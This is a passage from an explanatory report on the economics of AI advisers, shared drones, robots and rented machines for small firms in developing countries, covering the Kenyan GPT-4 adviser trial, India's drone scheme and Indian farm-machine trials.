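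A drone and its accessories cost about 1.4 million rupees, or $16,000 at roughly 87 rupees to the dollar, according to *Harvesting Benefits of Drone Technology in Agriculture* (Jain, Ashok and colleagues, 2025). The government offers 80% of the cost, up to 800,000 rupees, which leaves 600,000 for the groups to find. The federation can borrow this from a farm infrastructure fund, and the government pays three percentage points of the interest, according to narendramodi.in's *Cabinet approves central sector scheme for providing drones*.

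Hardly any group has had to pay for its drone. The government told parliament in July 2025 that fertiliser companies had handed out 1,094 drones in 2023–24 at their own expense, in an answer reprinted in Tripurainfo's *Implementation of Drone Didi Scheme* (2025). Only 500 of these count towards the scheme. The government gave the same figures in early 2026. Its Press Information Bureau put the total at 1,094 in February, and Down To Earth's *As told to Parliament* (2026) reports that a minister gave the figure of 500 in March, the last month of the three years in which the 15,000 were due. The companies have their own reasons to pay. IFFCO, for example, sells liquid fertilisers that drones can spray, and gives a discount of 100 rupees an acre on them. The scheme is therefore evidence of how a shared drone fares once a group has it, but offers very little evidence of whether a group could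 buy one.

#### How much the drones fly

Indian Cooperative reports that the scheme's guidelines call for each drone to cover at least 2,000 to 2,500 acres a year. Jain and colleagues telephoned 22 pilots in Uttar Pradesh and found that they covered an average of 158 acres in the main growing season of 2024, ranging from 3 to 500. Three seasons at that average would reach less than a quarter of the target.

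They counted acres, not days, but their other figures allow a rough estimate of the days. Spraying takes 11 minutes an acre, so 158 acres is about 29 hours in the air. A pilot with plenty of charged batteries could do that in four or five seven-hour days. One pair of batteries covers two or three acres and takes two hours to charge, so a pilot with a single pair would need about three weeks. Either way, the drone was idle for most of a three-month season.

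The pilots who did best lived under 3 km from the fertiliser company's centre, compared with nearly 11 km for the others. They were also more likely to have a relative as an assistant. These differences fit the complaints about repairs and transport, but the sample is too small to show which factor mattered most.

#### What the pilots earn

Reported incomes differ enormously:

| Who | Acres each | Income each, in rupees |
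|---|---|---|
| 22 pilots in Uttar Pradesh, one season (Jain and colleagues) | 158 | 47,647 |
| One pilot in Madhya Pradesh, one month (Feminism in India) | about 80 | 16,000–17,000 |
| More than 50 pilots in four states (NITI Aayog) | about 80 | about 12,000 |
| One pilot in Gujarat, one year (DeshGujarat) | not given | over 1,500,000 |

The first row probably shows takings before costs. Jain and colleagues give the price of drone spraying as 300 rupees an acre, and 158 acres at that price comes to about 47,400 rupees, almost exactly the reported income. The third row is an average calculated from the collective totals in *From Self-Help Groups to Drone Pilots*, a page by the government think tank NITI Aayog. Its headline describes incomes "worth lakhs" (hundreds of thousands of rupees). The totals come to about 150 rupees an acre.

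The earnings in these success stories may not all have come from spraying. The Gujarat pilot in DeshGujarat's *Rajkot woman earns ₹15 lakh in a year, Banaskantha woman ₹50k/month* (2025) would have had to spray 5,000 acres, twice the target, at 300 rupees an acre to earn 1.5 million rupees from spraying alone. NITI Aayog's *From Fields to Flight Paths* reports that fifteen women in Chhattisgarh earned around 100,000 rupees a year each and sprayed a little over 500 acres between them. At the 200 to 250 rupees an acre it quotes, 500 acres would bring each of them about 8,000 rupees, so the rest must have come from other work.

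At the Uttar Pradesh average, a drone with two such seasons a year would take in about 95,000 rupees, or 7% of its full price. A drone that lasted five years would lose 20% of its value a year to wear, so r in the loop is well below δ, even before counting batteries, transport or the pilot's time. A group that borrowed the 600,000 rupees would need more than six years of takings to repay it, even without interest. At the target of 2,000 acres, the drone would take in that much in a single year. The scheme's finances therefore depend almost entirely on how many acres each drone covers, and so far the typical drone covers too few.

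#### What goes wrong

Feminism in India's *In Madhya Pradesh, ‘NaMo Drone Didi’ And Their Drone Meet The Limits* (2026) follows Sangeeta Malviya, the pilot in the table's second row. Her battery lasted eight or nine minutes per flight, then needed half an hour to cool and nearly two hours to charge. When the drone's GPS failed, technicians took ten to fifteen days to come, and in this work a delay of a few days can mean missing the season. The battery later died, after its warranty had expired. A new one costs 40,000 to 50,000 rupees, about three good months of her takings. "We haven't earned enough to be able to invest that much money," she said. The drone has not flown since December 2025, though farmers still call to ask for it.

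Other reports suggest that her trouble is common. The Bridge Chronicle's *Namo Drone Didi Scheme* describes battery failures in Maharashtra, where pilots had received no spares, although the official package lists four extra sets. Jain and colleagues found that a pair of batteries lasts only about 500 acres. At the price Malviya would have to pay for a pair, battery wear alone costs 80 to 100 rupees of the 300-rupee fee for each acre. A study for the government found that 43% of pilots who had received no vehicle with the drone had trouble transporting it, and 69% said hiring a vehicle was expensive. The government has since offered an 80% subsidy on vehicles too.

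Malviya's battery is an example of the upkeep problem. The federation owns the drone, the fertiliser company is supposed to help with repairs, and the pilot earns the fees, but nobody had set aside the 50,000 rupees needed when the battery failed. Saving 100 rupees an acre from the first flight would pay for a new pair of batteries every 500 acres, if the fees were high enough to cover it.

### Software, phones and machines

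Owners gain little by pooling money for AI software. Ten of them could split a $20 subscription and pay $2 each, but there are already free versions, and software does not wear out or make users wait their turn. A group might still help its members use the software better. Women who meet every week can compare the assistant's answers, and a member who has learned to use it can show the rest. None of the savings-group trials above tested this.

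A rotating group suits phones better than joint ownership does, because each owner needs her phone all day. If ten members each paid $3.90 a month, the group could buy one $39 phone a month, and members would wait an average of five and a half months instead of the ten it would take to save alone. If the phone's AI assistant left an owner $7.50 a month better off after costs, as in the tailor's example, getting it four and a half months sooner would bring a one-time gain of about $34. Members who could raise $39 in a few weeks by other means would gain much less.

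Joint ownership can help small businesses get a machine they couldn't buy by saving alone, provided the machine is expensive, the members need it at different times, and they charge themselves for using it. The group can buy a second machine only if that charge is high enough. Suppose ten tailors share a $500 machine that loses 2% of its price a month. To cover that loss and buy another machine in two years, they need about $31 a month, or 26 cents an hour if they use the machine for 120 hours a month. If they use it for only 60 hours, the charge rises to 51 cents, and a tailor who earns 70 cents an hour by hand would have to earn almost three quarters more per hour on the machine to break even.

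## AI advice and what owners do with it

An owner who already has a phone can skip the joint purchase, but the assistant still has to raise her profit by more than it costs, which is roughly 5% of income for an owner earning $150 a month. Only one completed randomised trial, run in Kenya in 2023, appears to have tested this directly on small firms in a developing country.

### The Kenyan trial

Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 business owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. A lottery gave 322 of them free, unlimited use of a WhatsApp adviser that ran on GPT-4. The other 318 received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization (ILO). The guides served as a placebo because owners were unlikely to use them. Earlier research had found that owners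 seldom use such guides, and only one of the 640 ever mentioned them.

The median owner was 26 and had run a business for a year. Food, clothing and farming were the most common trades. Average profit before the trial was about 19,600 shillings a month, or roughly $120, so these owners earned about as much as the tailor in the earlier examples. But they were all on Facebook and most had college degrees, so they were probably better placed than most stallholders to benefit from a chatbot.

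Otis and colleagues spent months writing the adviser's instructions. They told it to act as a mentor to Kenyan owners with limited resources, avoid costly solutions and answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. An owner could type a suggestion's number to get more detail. They also warned users that the advice might be wrong, and told them to describe their business in detail instead of just asking how to make more money. Of the 322 owners, 275 tried the adviser. The typical user sent eight or nine messages, which is few for a trial meant to change how people run their businesses.

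The researchers surveyed everyone three times before the launch and four times after it, finishing in early November 2023. They combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one steadier index and detected no average effect. After the launch, owners with the adviser reported an average profit of 25,987 shillings a month, about 1% more than the 25,699 the others reported.

The trial could have missed a modest effect. In Otis and colleagues' February 2024 draft, the average estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results vary from firm to firm). The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.06 to 0.16. By the draft's conversion of 0.19 standard deviations to about 15% of revenue or profit, that is very roughly a 5% loss to a 13% gain. This range is too wide to show whether the average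 owner would earn back the 5% the tool costs her. The estimate also depended on a few very successful firms, and it fell to −0.01 when the researchers trimmed extreme values more heavily.

Some owners in the comparison group may have been using AI anyway. According to the trial's appendix, 38% of the group used ChatGPT at least once a week before the launch. But *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, a later article for managers by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80% of participants had never used ChatGPT or any similar tool. The two figures can't both be right. If the appendix is correct, the trial measured what a tailored AI adviser adds when over a third of owners already use a general one.

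### Strong and weak owners

In August 2023, before the follow-up surveys, Otis and colleagues registered a plan to compare owners who started out strong with those who started out weak. They split the owners at the median of the index from the first three surveys. Earlier experiments with AI had mostly found that the weakest workers gained the most. But in this study the weaker half did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, and the stronger half may have gained more than 15%.

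The loss is better established than the gain. One way to judge such estimates is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if the tool had no effect. Otis and colleagues adjusted theirs to allow for testing several things at once:

| Estimate | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|
| Average effect on all owners | 0.32 |
| Loss among weak owners | 0.02 |
| Gain among strong owners | 0.09 |
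| Difference between the two groups | 0.02 |

The gain among strong owners does not meet the usual threshold for reasonable evidence of an effect, a p-value under 0.05. The 2024 draft estimated that gain at 0.19 standard deviations, with a range from −0.02 to 0.38, or from about zero to about 30%. It estimated the weak owners' loss at 0.09 standard deviations, with a range from 0.03 to 0.15, or about 3% to 13%. The gain is harder to estimate precisely because a few of the stronger firms earn far more than the rest.

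The trial randomized access to the adviser but not owners' strength. Owners in the upper half might have had more experience, more cash to act on a suggestion or a better location, and the trial can't separate these explanations. Otis and colleagues also made planned comparisons of men with women and of regular ChatGPT users with others, and detected no difference in either case.

For the tailor earning $150 a month, a 15% gain would be $22.50, three times the $7.50 a month that the phone, data and her time cost. If the gain lasted, reinvestment would raise it to about 22% in the long run, but it would still be a one-off gain. A 10% loss would cost her $15 a month on top of the $7.50. If the loss lasted, lower reinvestment would leave her about 14% poorer in the long run. Nobody knows whether either effect lasts, because the surveys ended about three months after the launch.

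If ten owners pooled money to buy phones and use an adviser like this one, the members who most needed the extra income would be the most likely to end up worse off.

### Which suggestions owners carried out

In their published paper, Otis and colleagues find no sign that differences in the questions owners asked or the advice they received explain the split in results. Their first draft, of December 2023, reported that weak owners did worse because they asked for help with much more challenging tasks, but the researchers had dropped this explanation by February 2024. Accounts of the trial that repeat it rest on the first draft.

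Strong and weak owners sent the adviser about the same number of messages, on much the same subjects, from crop pests to customers who buy on credit. A program trained to tell the two groups apart did no better than guessing, whether it used their questions or the answers they received. The average user got nearly two dozen suggestions, and the advice influenced both groups. A word that appeared in it was more likely to turn up later when the owner described changes to the business.

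Weak and strong owners described different kinds of changes. Among weak owners, 41% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described what they had done, and the share was about 12 points higher among those with it. Among strong owners, the adviser made no clear difference to discounts or advertising, but those who had it were about 10 points more likely to credit the AI by name, and the changes they described were more specific to their trade. One cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories. A car-wash owner brought in a new detergent that customers wanted and sold cold sodas to people waiting. Another owner found a way to keep the power on during blackouts.

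Advice to offer a discount is easy to follow, but an owner can easily lose money on it. A trader who buys a shirt for $8 and sells it for $10 earns $2. If she cuts the price to $9, she earns $1 and has to sell twice as many shirts to make the same profit.

Two conversations in the appendix show owners finding problems with the advice at different stages, one after acting on it and the other before. A milk seller from the weaker half had lost customers after passing on a supplier's price rise. The adviser suggested smaller portions and bulk discounts and, when asked what else to sell, other dairy products. The seller bought yoghurt to sell, then reported that customers did not like it and that a reliable supplier was hard to find. The adviser's next list included cheese, ice cream and paid workshops on dairy products. The other owner, from the stronger half, ran a fast-food stall beside a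 minibus terminus. This owner objected at once that unusual dishes would push prices beyond what customers could pay, and got a second list built around cheap local ingredients and small trials with regular customers.

Still, this explanation is less secure than the split itself. The researchers looked for it after seeing the results, and it relies on what owners chose to write about their own businesses. The researchers had also planned seven survey measures of how the adviser might work, such as better management practices and better use of time, and none showed a clear effect after adjustment. Nor can discounts and advertising explain the whole fall in weak owners' revenue. If an extra 12% of weak owners took up these tactics and nothing else changed, each of them would have had to lose about 80% of her revenue to pull the group's average down by 10%. Other poor choices, such as the yoghurt,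 must have contributed, or owners who were already discounting must have cut their prices further.

### What a better model would change

The Kenyan owners used GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023. A stallholder today can use a much stronger model for free, but nobody appears to have repeated the Kenyan trial with a recent model and measured profits. The effect of the improvement has to be inferred from what went wrong in 2023.

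According to Otis and colleagues, each owner received both useful and harmful suggestions and had to choose among them. A model that left out the harmful ones would make choosing easier, and weak owners would have the most to gain. Before suggesting a discount on a shirt, for example, a better tool would get the shirt's cost from the owner, calculate whether she would lose money, and warn her if so. Current models can do this easily if they have the cost.

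AI advisers often lack the information they need about a particular business. The average question in the Kenyan trial was about fourteen words long, and the adviser had only what the owner typed. A stronger model will write a better general answer to such a question, but it still won't have the information that the shop next door already sells yoghurt. The researchers' later article recommends giving the tool the owner's accounts and some knowledge of her competitors. Educate!, an organisation that trains young people in East Africa, is developing a coach in Kenya along these lines. Its users log their sales and expenses each day, and the tool uses these figures in its calculations. This approach probably matters more than the choice of model, but it only works for owners who keep records.

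Larger firms are getting this connection ready-made. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT programme for small businesses* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI launched a programme that links ChatGPT to software such as Shopify, which runs online shops, and Intuit's accounting tools. The in-person training is in the United States. A vegetable seller who keeps records in a paper notebook, or keeps none, has no software to link to ChatGPT.

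Other obstacles have nothing to do with the model. The milk seller needed a yoghurt supplier. An owner advised to buy stock in bulk still needs the money to do it, and one who follows good advice on advertising may only take customers from her neighbours. If strong owners did gain from using the 2023 model, most of the gain came from knowing which of two dozen ideas suited their own business, information the model lacked.

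### Human advisers

Governments and charities have offered small firms advice from people for decades. Otis and colleagues cite a 2021 review by the economist David McKenzie, which found that business training brings modest but meaningful improvements. They judge that the gain for the strong owners in their trial, if real, matches that of the most effective programmes. They found no comparable gain for the average owner.

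Their later article lists hands-on consulting, personal mentoring and meetings with other owners as the methods that work best. Hands-on consulting raised productivity in the Indian textile firms. A consultant on the premises can see the stock piled in a corner, choose the two changes that matter and come back the next week to check on them. The Kenyan adviser handed over a list and left those jobs to the owner.

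Human help is also expensive. *AI business coaching*, by the providers of MAIA, an AI business coach used in Peru, Panama and Colombia, puts human coaching at hundreds of dollars per participant and MAIA's running cost at cents per user per month. Suppose human coaching costs $300 and raises an owner's income of $150 a month by 10%. It would take twenty months to pay back. An AI coach that raised her income by only 2%, or $3 a month, would produce gains above the provider's running cost almost at once, and a donor could reasonably prefer it. But the $3 would not cover the owner's own $7.50 in data, phone and time. If she already owns the phone and would buy the data anyway, only her time counts, and the $3 roughly covers an hour of it each week.

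MAIA's designers tried to copy the consultant's method. Each week the system picks one step for a particular business, supplies a plan and materials such as a sign or a price calculation, and follows up within a day. The designers think owners already know enough but fail to act, because programmes teach twenty or thirty practices and owners adopt one or two. The Kenyan result points to a different problem, since weak owners there did act and some of what they did lost them money. A weekly push would help owners who know enough but fail to act, and it could hurt owners like those in Kenya unless the system chooses the step well.

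MAIA's published results can't show which situation is more common. In a survey within the chat, 239 users reported an average sales gain of about $11 a month. An ILO-commissioned evaluation among Colombian coffee farmers found that 55% of 102 respondents had carried out recommended changes, and that formal registration had risen from 2% to 17%. Neither had a comparison group. In Kenya, owners who never had the adviser saw their average monthly profit rise by 28% over the trial, from about 20,100 to 25,700 shillings. They had received a set of guides that almost none of them read, but a before-and-after study would have attributed the large gain to the guides. Even if MAIA caused the whole $11 increase in sales, it would add about $5 a month in profit if users, like the Kenyan owners, kept about half their revenue.

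### When AI does the work

An AI assistant can also answer the customer or write the product listing itself. This leaves the owner less to judge, since a finished reply is easier to check than a plan for the business. It may also help weaker users more. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI reduced the gap in task performance between more and less educated people. The gap in their underlying skills remained, and it showed again when they did a follow-up exercise without AI.

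The best evidence from business comes from a large online marketplace where most sellers are small firms. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analysed seven randomised experiments that the platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two others were its consultants. In five of the experiments they could measure sales:

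| What the AI did | What it replaced | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Answered shoppers' questions before they bought | An automatic message saying no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreted and translated searches | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Wrote product descriptions | Human descriptions, or none | +2.1% |
| Wrote marketing messages for phones | A few standard messages written by staff | +1.6%, could be chance |
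| Rewrote the titles of Google advertisements | The sellers' own titles | −4.5%, could be chance |

The gains came from more shoppers buying something, while each buyer spent about the same as before. Returns did not rise and ratings did not fall, which makes it less likely that the AI had persuaded people to buy things they didn't want.

The AI's effect depended mostly on what was there before. The chatbot had the largest effect because it took over a job that nobody was doing. It did about as well as human staff when the platform compared them, and a chatbot that passed hard cases to a person sold 11.5% more than human staff alone, although this estimate is less certain. AI descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products that had fewer than fifty words of text, with no clear gain for products that had more. Advertisement titles were the only job in which the AI replaced text that sellers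 had written with search terms in mind, and Fang and colleagues suspect that it removed words that shoppers look for.

A small seller who can't answer messages at night, or in Polish, might expect a large effect from a chatbot, because the platform was in the same position before it introduced one. Fang and colleagues could compare small and large sellers in only three of the experiments, on searches, marketing messages and advertisement titles. The gains often looked larger for smaller and newer sellers, but most of the differences could have been chance. The platform tested the chatbot and the descriptions only on goods that it sold itself, so there are no estimates by seller size for the two tasks a small seller would most naturally hand over.

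The chatbot added about 27 cents in sales for each shopper who asked it a question. At that rate, a hundred such shoppers a month would bring her roughly $27 in extra sales. If half of that were profit, she would earn about $14, nearly twice the $7.50 cost. With thirty shoppers she would not cover the cost, and few market stalls have even thirty customers a month who write to them in advance. The platform also built and paid for the system, and some of the extra sales may have been taken from other sellers on the same site.

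Firms that are already growing fast can gain much more. *Mapping AI into Production* describes a field experiment with 515 high-growth startups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These firms found 44% more uses for it, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the comparison group. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower, although they grew faster. This is the closest any AI trial has come so far to showing self-financing growth. But revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, and founders of high-growth startups already have skills, equipment and access to large markets. Ten identical vegetable stalls on one street seem unlikely to get the same result. In the Kenyan trial, too, the strongest firms seem to have gained most.

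Anthropic gave its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 full control of a small vending business in its San Francisco office. The Kenyan researchers recount in their later article that the model sold some goods at a loss and gave others away, and the shop soon lost money. Claude Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, so the episode is a poor guide to what current models can do. But the model failed in a similar way to the weak owners in Kenya, by setting prices without enough regard for the margin. It makes sense for an owner with very little capital to first hand over tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as drafting a listing, and to keep control of prices and stock until she has reason to trust the tool with them.

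### Pilots without a comparison group

Charities and agencies have since given newer AI advisers to poorer people. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, added a WhatsApp chatbot powered by ChatGPT to its one-time grants of about $1,000 in rural Rwanda. GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) reports 21,169 messages and other interactions from 832 people between November 2025 and April 2026, about 25 each. People asked which businesses make quick profits and how to avoid being cheated when buying livestock. They also asked about sick children and quarrels with a spouse. Advice on these may be worth as much to them as business advice, but it will not show up in profits.

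The pilot measured use but not income. GiveDirectly tells the story of Latifah, a farmer who invested $300 in her land and saw her profit rise from $5 to $30 a week. An extra $25 a week would repay the $300 in twelve weeks. But she also had a cash grant and a new smartphone, which she used to check prices and send pictures to customers, and the charity chose her story to tell. Her case is evidence that a good investment exists, but it can't show how much the chatbot contributed.

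GiveDirectly reports that the tools work inconsistently in Kinyarwanda, that voice messages are often slow or unreliable, and that the models have far more information about Kigali than about village markets. These problems matter most for the poorest users, many of whom would rather speak than type. GiveDirectly plans to first compare different instructions for the chatbot, and then compare cash alone with cash plus the chatbot. It says it won't expand the programme unless the second comparison finds a meaningful improvement. That second comparison would come closer to testing self-financing growth than any other test planned so far, because it combines an adviser with the money to act on the advice.

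The ILO has a similar pilot called SABY, a WhatsApp adviser based on its business training course and run on MAIA's software. Tsipursky (2026), in *Africa's Informal Businesses Need an AI Dividend They Can Count*, reports ILO figures showing that 838 owners, mostly in Kenya, had exchanged more than 64,000 messages with it by July 2026. That is about 76 each, much more than the typical user in the 2023 trial, but the figures do not include profits. Tsipursky argues that a pilot should record sales, margins, fees, time and the cost of mistakes, both for users and for similar firms without the tool, before anyone pays to expand it. The weak owners in Kenya are a good reason to do so, because they would have looked like satisfied users if the trial had only counted messages.

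### Trials under way

Several randomised trials are now testing AI advisers on small firms, and none has reported results:

| Country | Participants | What the groups receive | Where profit or income comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 332 owners in Kampala | An AI mentor, or nothing | A main outcome |
| Indonesia | 600 informal firms | An AI assistant, business software, both or neither | A secondary outcome |
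| Tanzania | 3,000 owners and would-be owners | A voice assistant, recorded lessons, both or neither | Exploratory only |
| Pakistan | 200 clients of a rural programme | Business advice, emotional support, both or neither | One of several outcomes |

*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) studies an AI mentor meant to help owners understand their customers and find more of them. Owners had access to the mentor for a year, until mid-November 2026, so the trial will cover a period four times as long as the Kenyan one. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera et al., 2026) will compare an AI assistant, ordinary business software, and the two together. If AI advice is limited by a lack of business records, the group with both tools should do best. The final survey is due in 2027.

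The Tanzanian trial, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026), reaches people whom the others leave out. It tested an assistant that answers spoken questions in Kiswahili on a toll-free number, so an owner needs neither a smartphone nor data. Each participant had five free calls a month for six months. The researchers mainly want to know whether people borrow more sensibly, understand credit better and feel more able to solve business problems. The Pakistani pilot, J-PAL's *AI Saathi*, also serves people who can't read, but it has only fifty people in each group.

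Two related studies in Chile address an earlier step. *The Effect of Beliefs on Generative-AI Adoption by Entrepreneurs* (2025) reports that most microentrepreneurs there do not use AI and tests whether their beliefs about its benefits are the reason. Most of the digitally connected women in Malik and colleagues' survey, by contrast, already used it. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025) tests a short online course on using AI for tasks such as marketing and inventory.

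These trials may be too small to show whether the average owner's gain covers her costs. The Kenyan trial had 640 owners, and its results were consistent with anything from a 5% average loss to a 13% gain. The Ugandan trial has about half as many owners. The Indonesian trial has 150 firms in each group, and the Tanzanian researchers expect about 300 completed interviews per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The gain for strong owners in Kenya, the most hopeful figure in this field, was only 0.19. Longer trials and better models could produce effects large enough to detect easily. Otherwise, researchers will have to combine the results of several trials.

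## Robots and machines where labour is cheap

An AI adviser gives most owners something they never had, whereas a robot or a powered machine usually takes over work that somebody already does by hand. The machine's value to the owner therefore depends on what that person costs. Labour is very cheap in poor countries, so it is harder for a robot to earn back its price there than in a rich country.

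### When a machine is cheaper than a worker

Economists who study automation use a simple rule, which Latham-Proença applies task by task. A firm gives a task to a machine when

R/M ≤ w/H

Here R is the machine's yearly cost, including repayments, upkeep and power, and M is the number of units of work it does in a year. For a worker, w is the yearly wage and H is the number of units the worker does in a year.

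Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a companion post to Latham-Proença's technical note, illustrates the rule with a hypothetical robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle, the worker costs $65,000 a year, so the employer would save $15,000 by using the robot. In Lilongwe, Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the robot would lose the employer $48,000 a year.

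The wage gap somewhat overstates the difference in labour costs. A Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of what a Seattle accountant earns, but also completes fewer accounts a year, so the cost per account differs by much less than thirty to one.

Machines also cost more to own in poor countries and often do less work there. Firms borrow at higher interest rates, pay tariffs on imported equipment and may struggle to get the foreign currency to buy it. Power cuts stop machines, and when one breaks there may be no engineer nearby, as the drone pilot Sangeeta Malviya found.

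Latham-Proença combines all this into a single number, c, which is how many times worse the ratio of machine cost to labour cost is in the poorer country. If machine costs halve every h years, the poorer country adopts each machine later by

D = h × log₂(c)

If c is 10 and costs halve every three years, making up the difference takes about 3.3 halvings, a lag of ten years.

He could not measure c, so he estimated it from how much later new technologies reach poor countries than rich ones. The lag was about six years for the internet and about eight for mobile phones. He added a few years because poor countries also use new technologies less intensively once they arrive, and the resulting ten-year lag implies that c is about 10. The estimate is very sensitive to the lag. A five-year lag would imply that c is only about 3, and a twenty-year lag, which he considers a real possibility, would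 imply that it is about 100.

### What a robot would cost per day

Robot prices have fallen enough to make the comparison worth doing with real figures. According to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026), a Shenzhen manufacturer says that a humanoid robot able to do practical tasks now costs less than 100,000 yuan, or about $14,500. (This may be the cost of building one, in which case the buyer would pay more.)

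Suppose the robot lasts five years, costs a tenth of its price each year to maintain, and uses 60 cents of electricity a day. It works 300 days a year and does exactly what one worker does, an assumption that favours the robot. Both buyers borrow the whole price over five years, at 2% a month in Lilongwe and 0.5% a month in Seattle.

| | Lilongwe | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Loan repayments a year | $5,000 | $3,360 |
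| Upkeep a year | $1,450 | $1,450 |
| Electricity a year | $180 | $180 |
| Robot's cost per working day | $22.10 | $16.60 |
| Worker's pay per working day | $6.70 | $217 |

The robot would cost less than a tenth of the worker's pay in Seattle but more than three times the worker's pay in Lilongwe, mostly because wages there are so low. Even if the Lilongwe buyer could borrow at the Seattle rate, the robot would cost two and a half times as much as the worker.

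Running the robot for longer lowers the cost of each worker-day of output, because the repayments stay the same. Two shifts a day would bring it down to about $11.40 and running around the clock to $7.80, ignoring extra wear and charging time. Even $7.80 is more than the wage, and the owner would need customers for three times as much output. If power cuts and repairs stopped the robot one day in three, the cost on a single shift would rise to $32.90.

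Most owners could not get that loan either. The robot costs about eight years' income for somebody who earns $150 a month. If she had to repay the loan in one year, like the small loan in the earlier example, the instalments would be about $1,370 a month.

The robot would cost the same as the Lilongwe worker if it sold for about $4,100, and one humanoid already sells for only slightly more. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Unitree cut the starting price of its R1 from 39,900 yuan to 29,900, or about $4,350. On the same assumptions, the R1 would cost $7.05 a day. But it weighs only about 25 kg, and Unitree designed it as a platform for developers, schools and hobbyists, according to the Chinese financial newspaper 中国基金报's *宇树科技R1人形机器人降价* (2026). No workshop owner could expect it to do a carpenter's or a tailor's work for a full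 day. So the main obstacle may soon be what an affordable robot can do in a cramped workshop, rather than its price.

### When the machine does better work

The rule above applies when the machine makes the same goods as the worker, in the same quantity. If it makes better goods, or more of them, the owner should compare its cost with the wages saved plus the extra profit. The $14,500 robot costs $22.10 a day in Lilongwe and saves $6.70 in wages, so it has to add $15.40 a day in extra profit to break even.

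A workshop that sells thirty shirts a day could almost manage this if neater stitching let it charge 50 cents more per shirt. A tailor who sells three a day would need to charge about $5 more per shirt, half the price of a $10 shirt. This is one reason why machines of this kind suit larger firms, or several small firms that share a machine.

Cheaper machines that speed up the owner's own work can pay for themselves much more easily, because they don't have to replace a whole worker. On the same loan and upkeep terms, a $500 sewing machine costs about 75 cents a day. The tailor earns about 70 cents an hour, so the machine covers its cost if it saves her a little over an hour a day and she can fill that time with paid work. Similarly, the Ugandan carpenters' planer does in minutes a job that is slow to do well by hand. They rent it even though labour in Uganda is cheap too.

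For an owner with little money, the sewing machine is therefore a much more promising next purchase than the humanoid robot. But the calculation depends on her using the saved hour to produce more, and the best trial of machine rental found that people often use the time in other ways.

### Farm machines in India

Caunedo and Kala (2021), in *Mechanizing Agriculture*, ran a trial with about 7,100 farmers in 190 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. The typical farmer grew rice, cotton or maize on two acres. A lottery gave some farmers vouchers to rent equipment from local hire centres, which send a driver with a tractor and attachments when a farmer phones in an order. The vouchers covered about two hours' rental for small farms and three for larger ones. Some winners received half the value in cash instead, which made no clear difference to how much they used machines.

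Renting makes sense for these farmers because the average farmer uses machines for about six hours a season, and renting them for that time costs 4.6% of the purchase price.

Vouchers raised the share of farmers who rented from the centres by 30 percentage points, from 11%. Overall machine use rose by 1.4 hours an acre, all of it for preparing the land before planting. Averaged over everyone who won a voucher, including those who never used it, labour fell as follows:

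| Type of worker | Days per acre without a voucher | Days saved per acre |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the family | 14.5 | 2.3 |
| Women in the family | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Hired men | 27.8 | No clear change |
| Hired women | 38.0 | 4.4 |

Most of the saving came later in the season, in work that farmers still did by hand. Hired women worked about four fewer days an acre after the land was ready. Their main job is weeding, and Caunedo and Kala take this as a sign that machine-prepared fields are more uniform and need less work and checking afterwards. Supervision takes up the family's own time, since men in the family supervise the labour in 88% of households and only 3% report hired men doing so. With vouchers, each family member who supervised could oversee more hired workers.

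The trial found no detectable change in revenue or profit per acre. Spending on inputs such as seed and fertiliser fell by about 13%, and Caunedo and Kala use this saving to calculate a 77% return on the subsidy. That figure is hard to rely on as evidence of self-financing, because the saving should have raised profit and the trial detected no such increase.

Some of the family members who worked less on the farm earned more elsewhere, and others rested. The share of households with non-farm income did not change, but their income from it grew faster. In the current abstract, Caunedo and Kala estimate the total gain, measured as an equivalent rise in consumption, at 7.6%, with two thirds of it coming from leisure. The 2021 text put the total at only 0.9%. Both figures come from a model fitted to the trial's results, so they are less certain than the days of labour saved.

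Extra rest makes a family better off, but it doesn't bring in money for the next tractor rental. The trial also gives little evidence that farmers would have paid for the extra machine time themselves, since those who used the vouchers spent most of the subsidy and added no money of their own. In the model, an extra rupee spent on machinery returns 8.8% a season. A loan at 2% a month would cost about 10% over a five-month season, so a farmer who borrowed at that rate to rent more would lose money.

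### Extra hands in Sri Lanka

No trial appears to have put a robot in a microenterprise. The nearest comparisons are the Indian trial, which made a machine cheaper, and two others that gave small firms more labour, which is close to what a robot would give them.

De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2019), in *Labor Drops*, offered wage subsidies to randomly selected small urban firms in Sri Lanka. The owners were men aged 20 to 45, and most worked alone. The study mainly compared 250 firms that received the offer with 286 that did not. An owner who hired someone outside his close family for at least 30 hours a week received 4,000 rupees a month for six months and 2,000 a month for two more. The full subsidy covered about half the wage of an unskilled worker. Research assistants made 21 unannounced visits to the median firm to check that the worker was there.

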